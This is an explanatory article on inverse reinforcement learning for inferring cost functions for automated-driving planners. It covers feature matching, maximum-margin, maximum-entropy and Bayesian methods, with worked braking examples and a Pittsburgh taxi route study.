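# Inferring driving cost functions by inverse reinforcement learning, and what happens when the inferred cost is wrong

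## What is a driving cost function, and why infer it from human driving?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a goal that would explain observed behaviour. In automated driving, the behaviour is recorded human driving and the goal is a cost function, a rule that gives each driving situation or manoeuvre a number, where lower is better. A planner, the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path for the next few seconds, can then pick the path with the lowest cost. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the underlying problem in 2000. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues at the company Motional used an inferred cost to drive a car through dense traffic on the Las Vegas Strip (*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

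A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 40 metres behind another travelling at 12 m/s. If neither changes speed, they will collide in five seconds. The driver behind can hold speed for the moment, which loses no time and does no harm if the car ahead is about to turn off. Braking gently, at 1.6 m/s², matches the slower car's speed after five seconds and leaves a gap of 20 metres. Braking hard, at 5 m/s², matches it in 1.6 seconds and leaves almost 34 metres, but pushes everyone against their seat belts.

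| Manoeuvre | Peak braking (m/s²) | Distance lost after 5 s (m) | Shortfall below a 30 m gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Brake gently | 1.6 | 20 | 10 |
| Brake hard | 5 | 33.6 | 0 |

A planner needs weights to trade off comfort, progress and safety. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights are 1 on peak braking, 0.1 on each metre of progress lost and 0.3 on each metre by which the gap to the car in front is too short. The total cost is then 9.0 for holding speed, 6.6 for gentle braking and 8.4 for hard braking. The planner picks the lowest total and brakes gently, as most people would. Doubling the gap weight to 0.6 would make it brake hard, and halving it to 0.15 would make it hold its speed and hit the car in front.

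### States, trajectories and weights

A state, s, describes the situation at one moment. Phan-Minh and colleagues define it as the car's own speed, acceleration and steering; the type, outline and speed of every other road user; the map; the intended route; and about a second of history. An action, a, is what the driver does next with the pedals and steering wheel. A policy, π, is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each possible action. A trajectory, τ, is a sequence of positions, headings and speeds over a few seconds.

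Features are the measured quantities that enter the cost, like the three columns of the table. Phan-Minh and colleagues use, among others, time to collision, the distance and relative speed of the car ahead, and the highest jerk along the trajectory (jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it). With f(τ) for the list of a trajectory's features and w for the list of their weights, a linear cost is

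C(τ) = w · f(τ) = w₁f₁(τ) + w₂f₂(τ) + … + wₖfₖ(τ).

Some features are measured at each time step, and f(τ) is then their discounted sum over the trajectory, f(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ), where φ(sₜ, aₜ) gives the feature values at step t. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. At γ = 0.9, a feature value ten steps ahead counts for about a third of what it would count for now. A maximum, such as the highest jerk, is not a sum of this kind and has to be defined as a feature of the whole trajectory.

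The linear form goes back to early work such as *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). Its examples of driving features include whether the car has just hit another and whether it is in the middle lane. The paper uses rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed. Some driving costs are not linear in their features. The Motional planner passes its features through a neural network with about 88,700 trainable parameters before adding up a score, which makes the cost more flexible but harder to interpret.

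### The forward problem and the inverse problem

Finding the best driving for a given cost is the forward problem. In *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, Hu, Chang and Wang (2025) define it for a car as choosing the control inputs over a fixed number of steps that minimize the summed cost, while the car obeys its own dynamics, keeps its state and controls within their limits, and stays in collision-free space. Some of what matters in driving can therefore be a hard constraint, which needs no weight in the cost.

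When the future is uncertain, the planner has to weigh what each action may lead to. The standard tool is Bellman's equation, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out for rewards. In costs it reads

V(s) = minₐ [ c(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

Here c(s, a) is the cost of one step, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and V(s) is the lowest expected total cost from s onwards. The best action in each state is the one that attains the minimum. Solving this equation on a grid quickly becomes impractical. If four numbers describe a car (two for position, one each for heading and speed) and each takes 20 values, there are 160,000 states, and adding a second car raises the total to 25.6 billion. Phan-Minh and colleagues avoid this by generating 50 to 150 candidate trajectories in a typical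 scene, scoring each, and following the best one.

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defines the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In the notation above, this means finding weights w for which w · f(τ) is no higher for the trajectory a human drove than for any other the driver could have chosen. Abbeel and Ng relaxed the optimality assumption, requiring only that the expert try to optimise something, even if they don't succeed.

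Suppose the driver in the example brakes gently, and the weights on braking and lost distance are known to be 1 and 0.1. Then any weight between 0.18 and about 0.48 on the gap explains the choice. The ambiguity is worse if no weights are known beforehand. As Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, setting every weight to zero makes all driving equally good, so it fits whatever the driver did. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and treated it as the key issue from the outset. To resolve it, they preferred the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. Later fitting methods differ largely in what they use instead of that preference.

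### Why not set the weights by hand?

Almost nobody can state the weights, even though almost any competent driver can rank the three manoeuvres in the table. Abbeel and Ng wrote that a highway driver trades off following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. They said that they could drive but did not believe they could confidently specify a reward for driving well. In practice, engineers adjusted the weights until the behaviour looked right.

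Tweaking is slow because each weight affects every decision. If an engineer doubles the weight on the gap because the car follows too closely on a motorway, the car will also behave differently in a queue and at a merge. Phan-Minh and colleagues call the process painstaking and report that an improvement in one area often causes regressions elsewhere. Fan, Xia and colleagues (2018), who worked on the Apollo driving platform, report in *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* that tuning takes substantial human effort in simulation and road tests, and gets harder as the scenarios become more complicated.

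Some evidence suggests that fitted weights do better than tuned ones. *Driving with Style* (2019) reports that weights learned from human demonstrations outperformed those that motion-planning experts had set by hand. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) makes a cleaner comparison by keeping the module that predicts other traffic fixed and changing only the cost. Two costs learned by different IRL methods both produced more human-like plans than a manually tuned cost did, and differed little from each other. However, measuring human likeness favors a cost fitted to human driving, so the result supports using IRL in place of manual tuning but doesn't show whether the car is any safer.

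### Why not copy the actions?

An engineer who wants human-like driving can more directly copy the actions, without inferring a cost, by using behaviour cloning. This method treats the recordings as pairs of states and actions and trains a policy, usually a neural network, to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Its use in driving predates IRL. ALVINN, a neural network from 1988, learned to steer a van from human demonstrations.

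Its weakness is in states that good drivers rarely enter. Human drivers keep near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain very few examples of a car that is half a metre off centre and drifting. A small steering error by the copying policy puts the car in such a state. With so few examples to learn from, the policy's next prediction is likely to be worse, and the car drifts further. Gammelli and colleagues call this covariate shift, a mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the policy meets when driving. Testing the policy on held-out recordings will not reveal the problem, because the human's actions, not the policy's, determine what happens next in a recording. For the same reason, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success in closed loop, where the policy's own actions determine which situation it meets next.

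Compounding error is the classical limit on copying, but it is now less clear how much it should count against the method. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), recent theory has identified settings in which the guarantees for imitation do not worsen as the task gets longer. *Physical AI* recommends checking data coverage, training choices and the shift at deployment for the cause of a failure before blaming supervised learning itself. One remedy, DAgger, lets the learned policy act, asks the expert what to do in each state it reached, adds the answers to the data and retrains. For a car, this requires either giving an unfinished policy some control of the vehicle or having a very good simulator.

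A cost function assigns a number to the off-centre state, so a planner that recomputes its trajectory several times a second can steer back when doing so lowers the cost. But the cost is inferred from the same recordings and may be wrong where they contain few examples, so the car can still drift. Phan-Minh and colleagues attribute part of their planner's resistance to drift to a hand-written generator, rather than the cost, whose trajectories all bring the car back towards the lane centre.

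The better reason to infer a cost is that it may carry over to places where nobody recorded any driving. Gammelli and colleagues imagine a robot that must cross a city quickly and has an expert's routes to learn from. If it copies the routes, it learns to turn right at a particular junction, which doesn't help at a junction the expert never visited. It could still apply a learned preference for higher speed limits and fewer stop signs there. Abbeel and Ng observed that even on a single highway, blindly following an expert's trajectory would fail because the traffic is different each time. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) describe the difference between copying and inferring a cost as learning how an expert acts versus learning why.

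Rawat and Rust describe a large-scale application to route choice in Google Maps, which fitted a cost with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. This is evidence about how people choose roads, but it is little evidence about how they brake. Abbeel and Ng called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", but they offered this as the presupposition underlying reinforcement learning, and it has to be shown in each case. A weight on following distance learned on dry roads can be applied to wet ones, but it will be too low there unless the cost includes road condition as a feature.

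### Two aims that tolerate different errors

Ng and Russell saw two uses for IRL: acquiring skilled behaviour, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Ramachandran and Amir likewise distinguished between learning a policy from an expert and learning the reward for its own sake. Much confusion about whether IRL works comes from failing to separate these two goals.

For reproducing good driving, the true cost may never be needed. Let μ(π) be the average feature totals that policy π produces, and let π_H be the human's policy. Abbeel and Ng showed that if the two sets of averages lie within a distance ε of each other, then for any weights w of length at most 1,

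|w · μ(π) − w · μ(π_H)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(π_H)‖ ≤ ε.

The bound covers all such weights, including the driver's real ones. A planner that matches the human on every feature therefore does about as well as the human by the human's own standard, provided that standard depends only on features the planner measures. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the underlying reward.

This solution doesn't work for someone who wants to know what drivers actually want. Economists are often in that position. Rawat and Rust cite a study that estimated Danish car buyers' preferences under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then used them to predict behaviour and welfare under tax rates with little precedent in the data. In AI safety, Owain Evans and a co-author note that Russell and others have proposed IRL as a way of learning human values. For these purposes, wrong weights give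 a wrong answer even if they produce the right behaviour.

The two-car example shows how much the standards can differ. With the other weights as before, gap weights of 0.2 and 0.45 both lead to gentle braking from 40 metres, so it makes no difference in that scene which one the driver has, and no recording of it could distinguish them. If the cars start 30 metres apart at the same speeds as before, a weight of 0.45 makes hard braking the lowest-cost option, while a weight of 0.2 favours holding speed, which ends in a collision unless a safety filter (a hand-written check for dangerous trajectories) rules it out.

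Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, formalise this as two possible standards for a learned reward. It must either have the same optimal policies as the true reward or meet the much stricter standard of ranking all policies in the same order. They think the stricter standard may be more appropriate where nobody can compute an optimal policy, as in most complex environments, which surely include road traffic. A planner that chooses from 50 to 150 candidate manoeuvres may not have the best one on its list, and its choice then depends on whether the cost ranks the remaining candidates correctly.

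## How does inverse reinforcement learning compute a cost from demonstrations?

Suppose we have recordings of many drivers approaching the same slower car. Seventy per cent braked gently, 20 per cent held their speed and 10 per cent braked hard. The table scores each manoeuvre on only two features, discomfort and closeness to the car ahead, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Manoeuvre | Discomfort | Closeness | Share of drivers |
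|---|---|---|---|
| Brake gently | 1 | 1 | 70% |
| Hold speed | 0 | 3 | 20% |
| Brake hard | 4 | 0 | 10% |

The demonstrated averages are 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.1 for discomfort and 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.3 for closeness. The drivers chose different manoeuvres, so a single cost function can make all their choices optimal only if it gives the three manoeuvres the same cost. With these features, that happens only when both weights are zero. A useful method must therefore allow for some demonstrations that are not optimal under the cost it infers.

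### Matching the driver's features

By the bound given earlier, a policy whose average features match the human's does about as well as the human under any linear cost on those features. Abbeel and Ng find such a policy as follows:

1. Average the features over the demonstrations.
2. Pick any policy and compute its average features.
3. Find the weights under which the human beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
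4. Solve the forward problem for those weights. This gives a new policy, whose average features go on the list.
5. Return to step 3, and stop when the margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε.

Step 3 requires a quadratic program. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version that keeps a running mixture of the policies found so far and takes the weights from the difference between the mixture's average features and the human's. For example, if the first policy always brakes hard, its features are (4, 0). Subtracting the human's (1.1, 1.3) gives cost weights of (2.9, −1.3), and the lowest-cost manoeuvre under those weights is to hold speed. The mixture of these two policies that comes closest to the human holds speed 62 per cent of the time and brakes hard 38 per cent of the time, with average features of (1.52, 1.86). Subtracting the human's averages again gives new weights of (0.42, 0.56).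 Gentle braking has a cost of 0.98 under these weights and the other two manoeuvres have a cost of 1.68 each, so gentle braking joins the mixture. The best proportions are then 69 per cent gentle braking, 19 per cent holding speed and 12 per cent hard braking. After these two rounds, the distance to the human's averages has fallen from 3.2 to 0.07.

The first set of weights rewarded driving close to the car in front. This did no harm because the algorithm used the weights only to generate another policy for the mixture.

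The mixture would be an odd way to control a car, because Abbeel and Ng draw one policy at random at the start of a trajectory and follow it to the end. About one trip in eight would therefore use the policy that always brakes hard. The averages match over many trips, but a passenger experiences only one of them. As an alternative, they suggest that the designer look through the policies and pick an acceptable one.

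Two theorems put limits on the effort. The number of rounds grows with the number of features k and with the precision required, and does not depend on how many states there are. The number of demonstrations has a similar bound. For the policy to come within ε of the human's total reward with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

demonstrations. With 15 features, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of one tenth of the highest possible total, this comes to about 19,000. The bound covers the worst case, and their own driving experiment used one demonstration per style.

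Both theorems assume that the true reward is linear in the measured features. If the reward also contains a term that the features don't capture, and that term is at most e in magnitude at each step, it can add up to at most e/(1 − γ) over a whole trajectory. This applies to both the human and the learned policy, so the gap between them can widen by up to 2e/(1 − γ), or 20e at γ = 0.9. Abbeel and Ng call this graceful degradation. That description fits a missing feature such as a slight preference between lanes, but it fits much less well if the features omit pedestrians, because e is then much larger.

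### Five ways to drive on a simulated highway

Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a simulated three-lane highway. The car travelled at a fixed 25 m/s, faster than all other traffic, and could drive in any lane or off the road on either side. Because it couldn't slow down, it sometimes had to leave the road to avoid a crash. Five of the 15 features recorded which lane or verge the car was in, and the other ten recorded the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately bad. After 30 rounds of the algorithm, the experimenters chose a policy by inspection.

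The table gives the share of time spent in collision and the collision weight that produced the chosen policy, with the weight's sign reversed so that a positive number is a cost.

| Style | In collision, human | In collision, learned policy | Cost weight on collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | 0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | −0.234 |
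| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | 0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars in the right lane | 6.0% | 5.7% | −0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring all other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | −0.009 |

The learned policies broadly reproduced every driving style but differed in some details. For instance, the nasty driver spent 47 per cent of the time in the middle lane, while the policy learned from that driver spent 32 per cent.

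The weights are less reliable than the behaviour. In the last style the driver was indifferent to other cars, yet the inferred function assigns a slightly lower cost to hitting them. It also penalises the right lane almost twice as heavily as the left, although the driver used neither. Abbeel and Ng found that the weights generally made intuitive sense, but note that their theory gives no guarantees about them. They did not specify a true reward for any of the styles, so they could not measure how well the policies did by the driver's own standard.

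They could do so in a grid world, a toy environment of 128 by 128 cells in which they had set the rewards. There the method came close to the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than three methods that copied the expert's actions needed.

### Fitting a cost by its margin

Another approach treats the weights as the thing to be learned and the planner as part of the training procedure. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, look for the smallest weights that make each demonstrated trajectory cheaper than every alternative by a margin. The margin grows with L(τ), a measure of how much the alternative differs from the demonstration, such as the number of places it visits that the human did not. For a demonstration τ_H, the condition is

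w · f(τ_H) ≤ w · f(τ) − L(τ) + ζ for every alternative τ.

The slack ζ lets a demonstration violate the condition for a penalty, so one unusual driver doesn't make the problem unsolvable. If every driver in the example had braked gently, and L were 1 for each of the other two manoeuvres, the smallest weights that satisfy the condition without slack would be (0.6, 0.8). Gentle braking would then have a cost of 1.4, and the other two manoeuvres would each have a cost of 2.4. Zero weights no longer satisfy the condition because they leave no margin.

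To fit the weights, Ratliff and colleagues repeatedly run the planner with L(τ) subtracted from the cost, which artificially lowers the cost of trajectories unlike the demonstration. If the planner returns a different trajectory from the human's, they move the weights in the direction of that trajectory's features minus the human's. For example, if the planner's trajectory is rougher, the weight on discomfort increases. The procedure needs only a planner fast enough to run many times.

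Inverse reinforcement learning has been tested on route planning for off-road robots. A single example path that kept to the road, drawn on a satellite image, produced a cost that also kept the planner on roads in another part of the map. An example path that stayed among the trees produced a cost that made the planner choose routes hidden by trees. A classifier trained to predict the next move directly was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time on individual moves, but the paths it produced were still poor.

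The margin method is awkward to apply to traffic, however. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it has significant drawbacks when no single cost makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. This is usually the case when drivers behave differently from one another, or when the same driver's behaviour varies from day to day. Slack lets the method tolerate these differences, but the fitted cost does not give the probability that a driver will brake hard. According to Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, maximum entropy had become the dominant choice by 2018, and the margin method had been used mainly in early work.

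### The maximum-entropy model

Ziebart and colleagues return to feature matching but apply it to a probability distribution over trajectories. Let P(τ) be the probability that a driver takes trajectory τ, and let f̄ be the average features of the demonstrations. Matching requires

Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̄, with the sum running over all trajectories.

Many distributions usually satisfy this. Suppose discomfort, with its average of 1.1, were the only feature in the example. In one matching distribution, 97 per cent of drivers brake gently and 3 per cent brake hard. In another, 72.5 per cent hold speed and 27.5 per cent brake hard. The average alone is no basis for choosing between them.

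Their solution is to take the matching distribution with the highest entropy, H = −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ). Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread, so this choice adds no preference between trajectories beyond what the matching requires. With discomfort as the only feature, it gives about 45 per cent holding speed, 36 per cent braking gently and 18 per cent braking hard. These shares match the average discomfort exactly but are far from what the drivers did, so the result depends heavily on including closeness as a feature too.

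The form of the distribution follows from Lagrange multipliers, the standard way to maximise something under constraints. Each feature's constraint gets a multiplier wᵢ, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 gets a multiplier ν. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero gives

−ln P(τ) − 1 − w · f(τ) − ν = 0.

Solving for P(τ) and choosing ν so that the probabilities sum to 1 gives

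P(τ) = exp(−w · f(τ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(−w · f(τ′)).

The multipliers are therefore the weights of a linear cost. Trajectories with equal costs are equally probable, and each extra unit of cost divides the probability by e, about 2.7. Z(w) is the partition function, the sum over all possible trajectories τ′ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ziebart and colleagues use rewards instead of costs, so their signs are reversed.

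It remains to find the weights. The standard choice is the set that makes the recorded driving most probable. Averaged over the demonstrations, the log-likelihood is

ℓ(w) = −w · f̄ − ln Z(w).

The first term falls as the demonstrated trajectories become more costly. The second rises as all trajectories taken together become more costly, so the fit improves when the weights penalise the alternatives more than they penalise what people did. Differentiating ln Z(w) with respect to wᵢ gives

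∂ ln Z / ∂wᵢ = (1/Z) Σ −fᵢ(τ) exp(−w · f(τ)) = −Σ P(τ) fᵢ(τ),

and the gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

∇ℓ(w) = Σ P(τ) f(τ) − f̄.

The gradient is the model's expected features minus the demonstrated ones. The weight on discomfort goes up if the model's driving is rougher than the human driving, and down if it is gentler. The update resembles the margin method's, but uses the average over all trajectories instead of a single rival. At the best fit the gradient is zero, so the expected features match the demonstrated ones and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies to a policy that samples from P.

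The second derivative of ℓ is minus the covariance matrix of the features, so the log-likelihood has no false peaks where the fitting could get stuck, but it may have no peak at finite weights. If every driver in the example had braked gently, doubling the weights would always improve the fit, and the weights would grow without limit unless the method also penalised large ones.

### The three manoeuvres, worked through

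When the weights are all zero, all three manoeuvres have zero cost, so the model gives each a probability of one third. The expected discomfort is then (1 + 0 + 4)/3 = 1.67 and the expected closeness is (1 + 3 + 0)/3 = 1.33. Subtracting the demonstrated values of 1.1 and 1.3 gives a first gradient of (0.57, 0.03).

Closeness matters too, but this gradient is almost all on discomfort because the model's closeness happens to be nearly right at the starting weights. Moving the weights by half the gradient, to (0.28, 0.02), makes hard braking less likely and holding speed much more likely. The model's closeness is then too high, and the next gradient is (−0.09, 0.48), almost all on closeness. The two weights have to be fitted together because changing either one shifts probability between manoeuvres that differ in both discomfort and closeness.

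| Weights (discomfort, closeness) | Brake gently | Hold speed | Brake hard | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 33% | 33% | 33% | (0.57, 0.03) |
| (0.28, 0.02) | 37% | 47% | 16% | (−0.09, 0.48) |
| (1.03, 1.14) | 70% | 20% | 10% | (0, 0) |

An example this small also has an exact solution. Under the model, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference in cost, because Z cancels. Gentle braking is 3.5 times as common as holding speed and 7 times as common as hard braking. With w₁ for discomfort and w₂ for closeness,

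3w₂ − (w₁ + w₂) = 2w₂ − w₁ = ln 3.5 ≈ 1.253,

4w₁ − (w₁ + w₂) = 3w₁ − w₂ = ln 7 ≈ 1.946.

Substituting w₁ = 2w₂ − 1.253 into the second equation gives 5w₂ ≈ 5.704. So w₂ ≈ 1.14 and w₁ ≈ 1.03.

As a check, gentle braking has a cost of 1.03 + 1.14 = 2.17, holding speed 3 × 1.14 = 3.42 and hard braking 4 × 1.03 = 4.12. The exponentials of the negative costs are 0.1142, 0.0327 and 0.0162, which sum to 0.1631. Dividing each by the sum returns the probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent.

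The fit reproduces all three frequencies because they have only two independent ratios, which two weights are enough to set. With 50 manoeuvres, a two-weight model would still match the average features but generally not the individual frequencies.

The size of the weights now also affects the predictions. Doubling both weights leaves the ranking of the manoeuvres unchanged but raises the predicted share of gentle braking to 91 per cent. Large weights mean that drivers nearly always take the lowest-cost option, while weights near zero mean that they choose almost at random. The data now also rule out zero weights.

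A planner that minimises this cost brakes gently every time instead of reproducing the drivers' mix of actions, so its features are (1, 1) rather than their average of (1.1, 1.3). Its inferred cost is 2.17, lower than the drivers' average of 2.61. Whether that is a real improvement depends on whether the drivers who held their speed or braked hard were making mistakes, as the model assumes, or had reasons that the two features don't capture.

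### Summing over all paths

With three manoeuvres, Z is a sum of three terms. With three exits at each of 20 junctions, there are about 3.5 billion possible routes, too many to list. Ziebart and colleagues instead work backwards, much as Bellman's equation does, starting with a value of 1 for every possible end state. One step earlier, the value of an action is the value of the state it leads to, multiplied by the exponential of minus the step's cost, and the value of a state is the sum of its actions' values. Repeating this for the length of the route sums over all the paths. Dividing an action's value by its state's value gives the probability of that action. A forward pass then uses these probabilities to compute the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's features by its expected visits and adding the results gives the expected features for the gradient.

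This is exact for a road map, where a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. It is only approximate when chance affects what happens next, as it does when other drivers are involved. Ziebart and colleagues then multiply each path's exponentiated cost by the probability of its chance events, which assumes that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. This approximation makes risky choices look better than they are. For example, a manoeuvre that costs 0 half the time and 10 the other half has an average cost of 5, but its averaged exponential is 0.5, which is equivalent to a guaranteed cost of only 0.69. The model therefore predicts that drivers will take such risks far more often than their dislike of the bad outcome would suggest, and fitting it to cautious drivers can distort the weights. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart,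 Maas and colleagues, 2009) later extended the approach to random dynamics. A later variant, maximum causal entropy, makes each choice depend only on what the driver could have known by then.

For a car moving through continuous space among other road users, even the backward pass is usually infeasible, so applications to recorded traffic have to approximate Z.

### What taxi drivers in Pittsburgh preferred

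Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum-entropy IRL on the routes of 25 Yellow Cab drivers, recorded by GPS over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. Their map of Pittsburgh and its surroundings had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 transitions between them. They divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too noisy or too circular. They used a fifth of the remaining trips for fitting and kept 7,403 for testing.

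The cost had 22 features, which were the number of miles of the route in each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind, from straight on to hard right. To save computation, the sum in Z covered only a fixed class of reasonably good routes. Each method had to predict the route of a test trip from its start and destination.

| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
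|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by road speed | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Turn-by-turn choice model | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Cheapest route under the turn-by-turn costs | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Maximum entropy did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. It beat the fastest route by more than six percentage points in shared distance, which shows that the drivers cared about something besides nominal travel time. It beat the strongest competing model by only about one point. Its advantage is clearer in the log probabilities, where a difference of 1.06 means that it gave a typical real route almost three times the probability that a competing model did.

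The turn-by-turn model performs worse because it divides probability among the exits at each junction, according to the cost of the best route beyond each one. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. The turn-by-turn model gives the separate path a probability of one half and each of the others one quarter. On the return trip, the junctions come in a different order, so the probabilities change for the same paths. The maximum entropy model gives each path one third in both directions. A cost fitted with the turn-by-turn model has to account for preferences that come only from where the junctions are.

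People can read and interpret the fitted cost, a practical advantage over a copied policy. Expressed in seconds of driving, the cost adds 1.4 seconds for every road segment, whatever its length, which penalizes routes made up of many short streets. The model can also estimate where a driver is going from the part of the route already driven. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, used the taxi data to predict the next turn and the destination as well as the route.

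Nearly half of the test trips still differed from the predicted route for more than a tenth of their distance. The features did not include the time of day or the weather, so the model could not represent a driver who avoids a particular bridge only at rush hour. Like the Google Maps application, the study provides little information about how people follow other cars or brake.

### Keeping a distribution over costs

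*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Ramachandran and Amir, keeps a probability distribution over cost functions, whereas the methods above return one set of weights or one policy, however few demonstrations there were. The distribution starts as a prior, for example that most states have no special cost, and each observed action updates it by Bayes' rule. The likelihood of an action falls exponentially with the lowest expected cost that can follow it, at a rate α that reflects how reliably the driver picks good actions. For a single choice with α = 1 this is the maximum-entropy model, so with a flat prior the distribution in the three-manoeuvre example peaks at the same weights, (1.03, 1.14). The distribution also shows how uncertain those weights are. After ten observed choices in the proportions 7, 2 and 1, their standard deviations are roughly 0.5 and 0.6, by the usual normal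 approximation. After 1,000 choices in the same proportions, they are about 0.05 and 0.06. In realistic problems the distribution has no convenient formula, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it with a random walk through the space of rewards. They also prove that planning with the average reward minimises expected loss, because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards. A planner that does this behaves the same for any two distributions with the same average, so the spread makes the car more cautious only if the planner uses it in some other way.

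### Costs that are not linear

Maximum-entropy fitting also works for costs without a simple list of weights, such as the neural network in Motional's planner. If Cθ(τ) is the cost that a network with parameters θ assigns to a trajectory, the gradient of the average log-likelihood becomes

∇ℓ(θ) = Σ P(τ) ∇Cθ(τ) − (average of ∇Cθ over the demonstrations).

For a linear cost, ∇C is the list of features, so the formula reduces to the earlier one. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes how the same mismatch serves as the error signal for training the network by backpropagation, the standard way of adjusting a network's parameters. It also describes guided cost learning, which replaces the sum over all trajectories with samples from a policy and keeps improving that policy against the current cost, so that the samples concentrate on low-cost trajectories.

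With a neural network cost, the training objective no longer has a single peak, so two training runs on the same recordings can end with different networks. The parameters have no individual meaning, so an engineer can't read off a penalty of 1.4 seconds per road segment and judge whether it is sensible. The fit also no longer has to match features such as discomfort and closeness, because it now equates averages of ∇Cθ, which need not include them.

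## How is the method applied to recorded traffic?

The partition function Z sums over every possible trajectory, and a car on a real road can follow a continuum of them. Five seconds of driving, with a new acceleration and steering angle every tenth of a second, takes 100 numbers to describe. Even if each number could take only ten values, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ trajectories to sum. Ziebart and colleagues' backward pass doesn't help, because two cars on a coarse grid already have billions of states. *Diversity in Action* (2020), which infers the rewards of several interacting agents, describes Z as the most daunting part of maximum-entropy IRL in such spaces. Studies of traffic therefore replace Z with something computable, and the replacement affects the inferred weights.

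### Approximating around the demonstrated path

One replacement uses only the neighbourhood of the path that the driver took. Levine and Koltun's *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) treats the cost as a function of the list of controls u. Near the demonstration, it approximates the cost by its value, its gradient g and its matrix of second derivatives H:

C(u′) ≈ C(u) + g · (u′ − u) + ½ (u′ − u)ᵀ H (u′ − u).

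With this Laplace approximation, exp(−C) has the shape of a Gaussian, whose integral has a known formula. For n controls, the log-likelihood becomes

ln P(u) ≈ −½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ ln |H| − (n/2) ln 2π.

The first term is highest when the cost is flat at the demonstrated path, so no small change in steering or braking would lower the cost. The second term is higher when the cost curves up steeply on either side. Suppose drivers choose only how hard to brake, b, and the cost is w(b − 1.6)². If the mean squared difference between their braking and 1.6 m/s² is 0.25, the average log-likelihood is −0.25w + ½ ln 2w plus a constant, which peaks at w = 2. If their braking varied more around 1.6 m/s², the inferred weight w would be lower.

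The method assumes that the driver's path was good compared with similar paths, which is easier to believe than that it was the best path overall. However, it ignores all alternatives that aren't similar. A driver who merges behind a lorry could perhaps have merged ahead of it, but the approximation leaves out that option. The fit therefore reflects how precisely the driver carried out the chosen manoeuvre, but gives little information about why they chose it.

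Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard took a different shortcut in 2015 to learn individual driving styles from highway demonstrations. They computed the optimal trajectory for the current weights and used its features in place of the model's expected features. Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) argue in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that assuming a single trajectory is too strong, because human driving can be suboptimal or have several good solutions. The shortcut also brings back the problem of zero weights. If Z contains only the optimal trajectory, the log-likelihood is the optimal cost minus the demonstrated cost. This difference is at most zero, and setting all the weights to zero reaches that maximum.

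### Sampling the alternatives

Huang and colleagues instead generate a few dozen candidate trajectories from the same starting state as the demonstration and treat them as the driver's only options. Z is then a short sum, as it was for the three manoeuvres. The approach also suits planners such as Motional's DriveIRL and the later TreeIRL, which already choose from a finite list.

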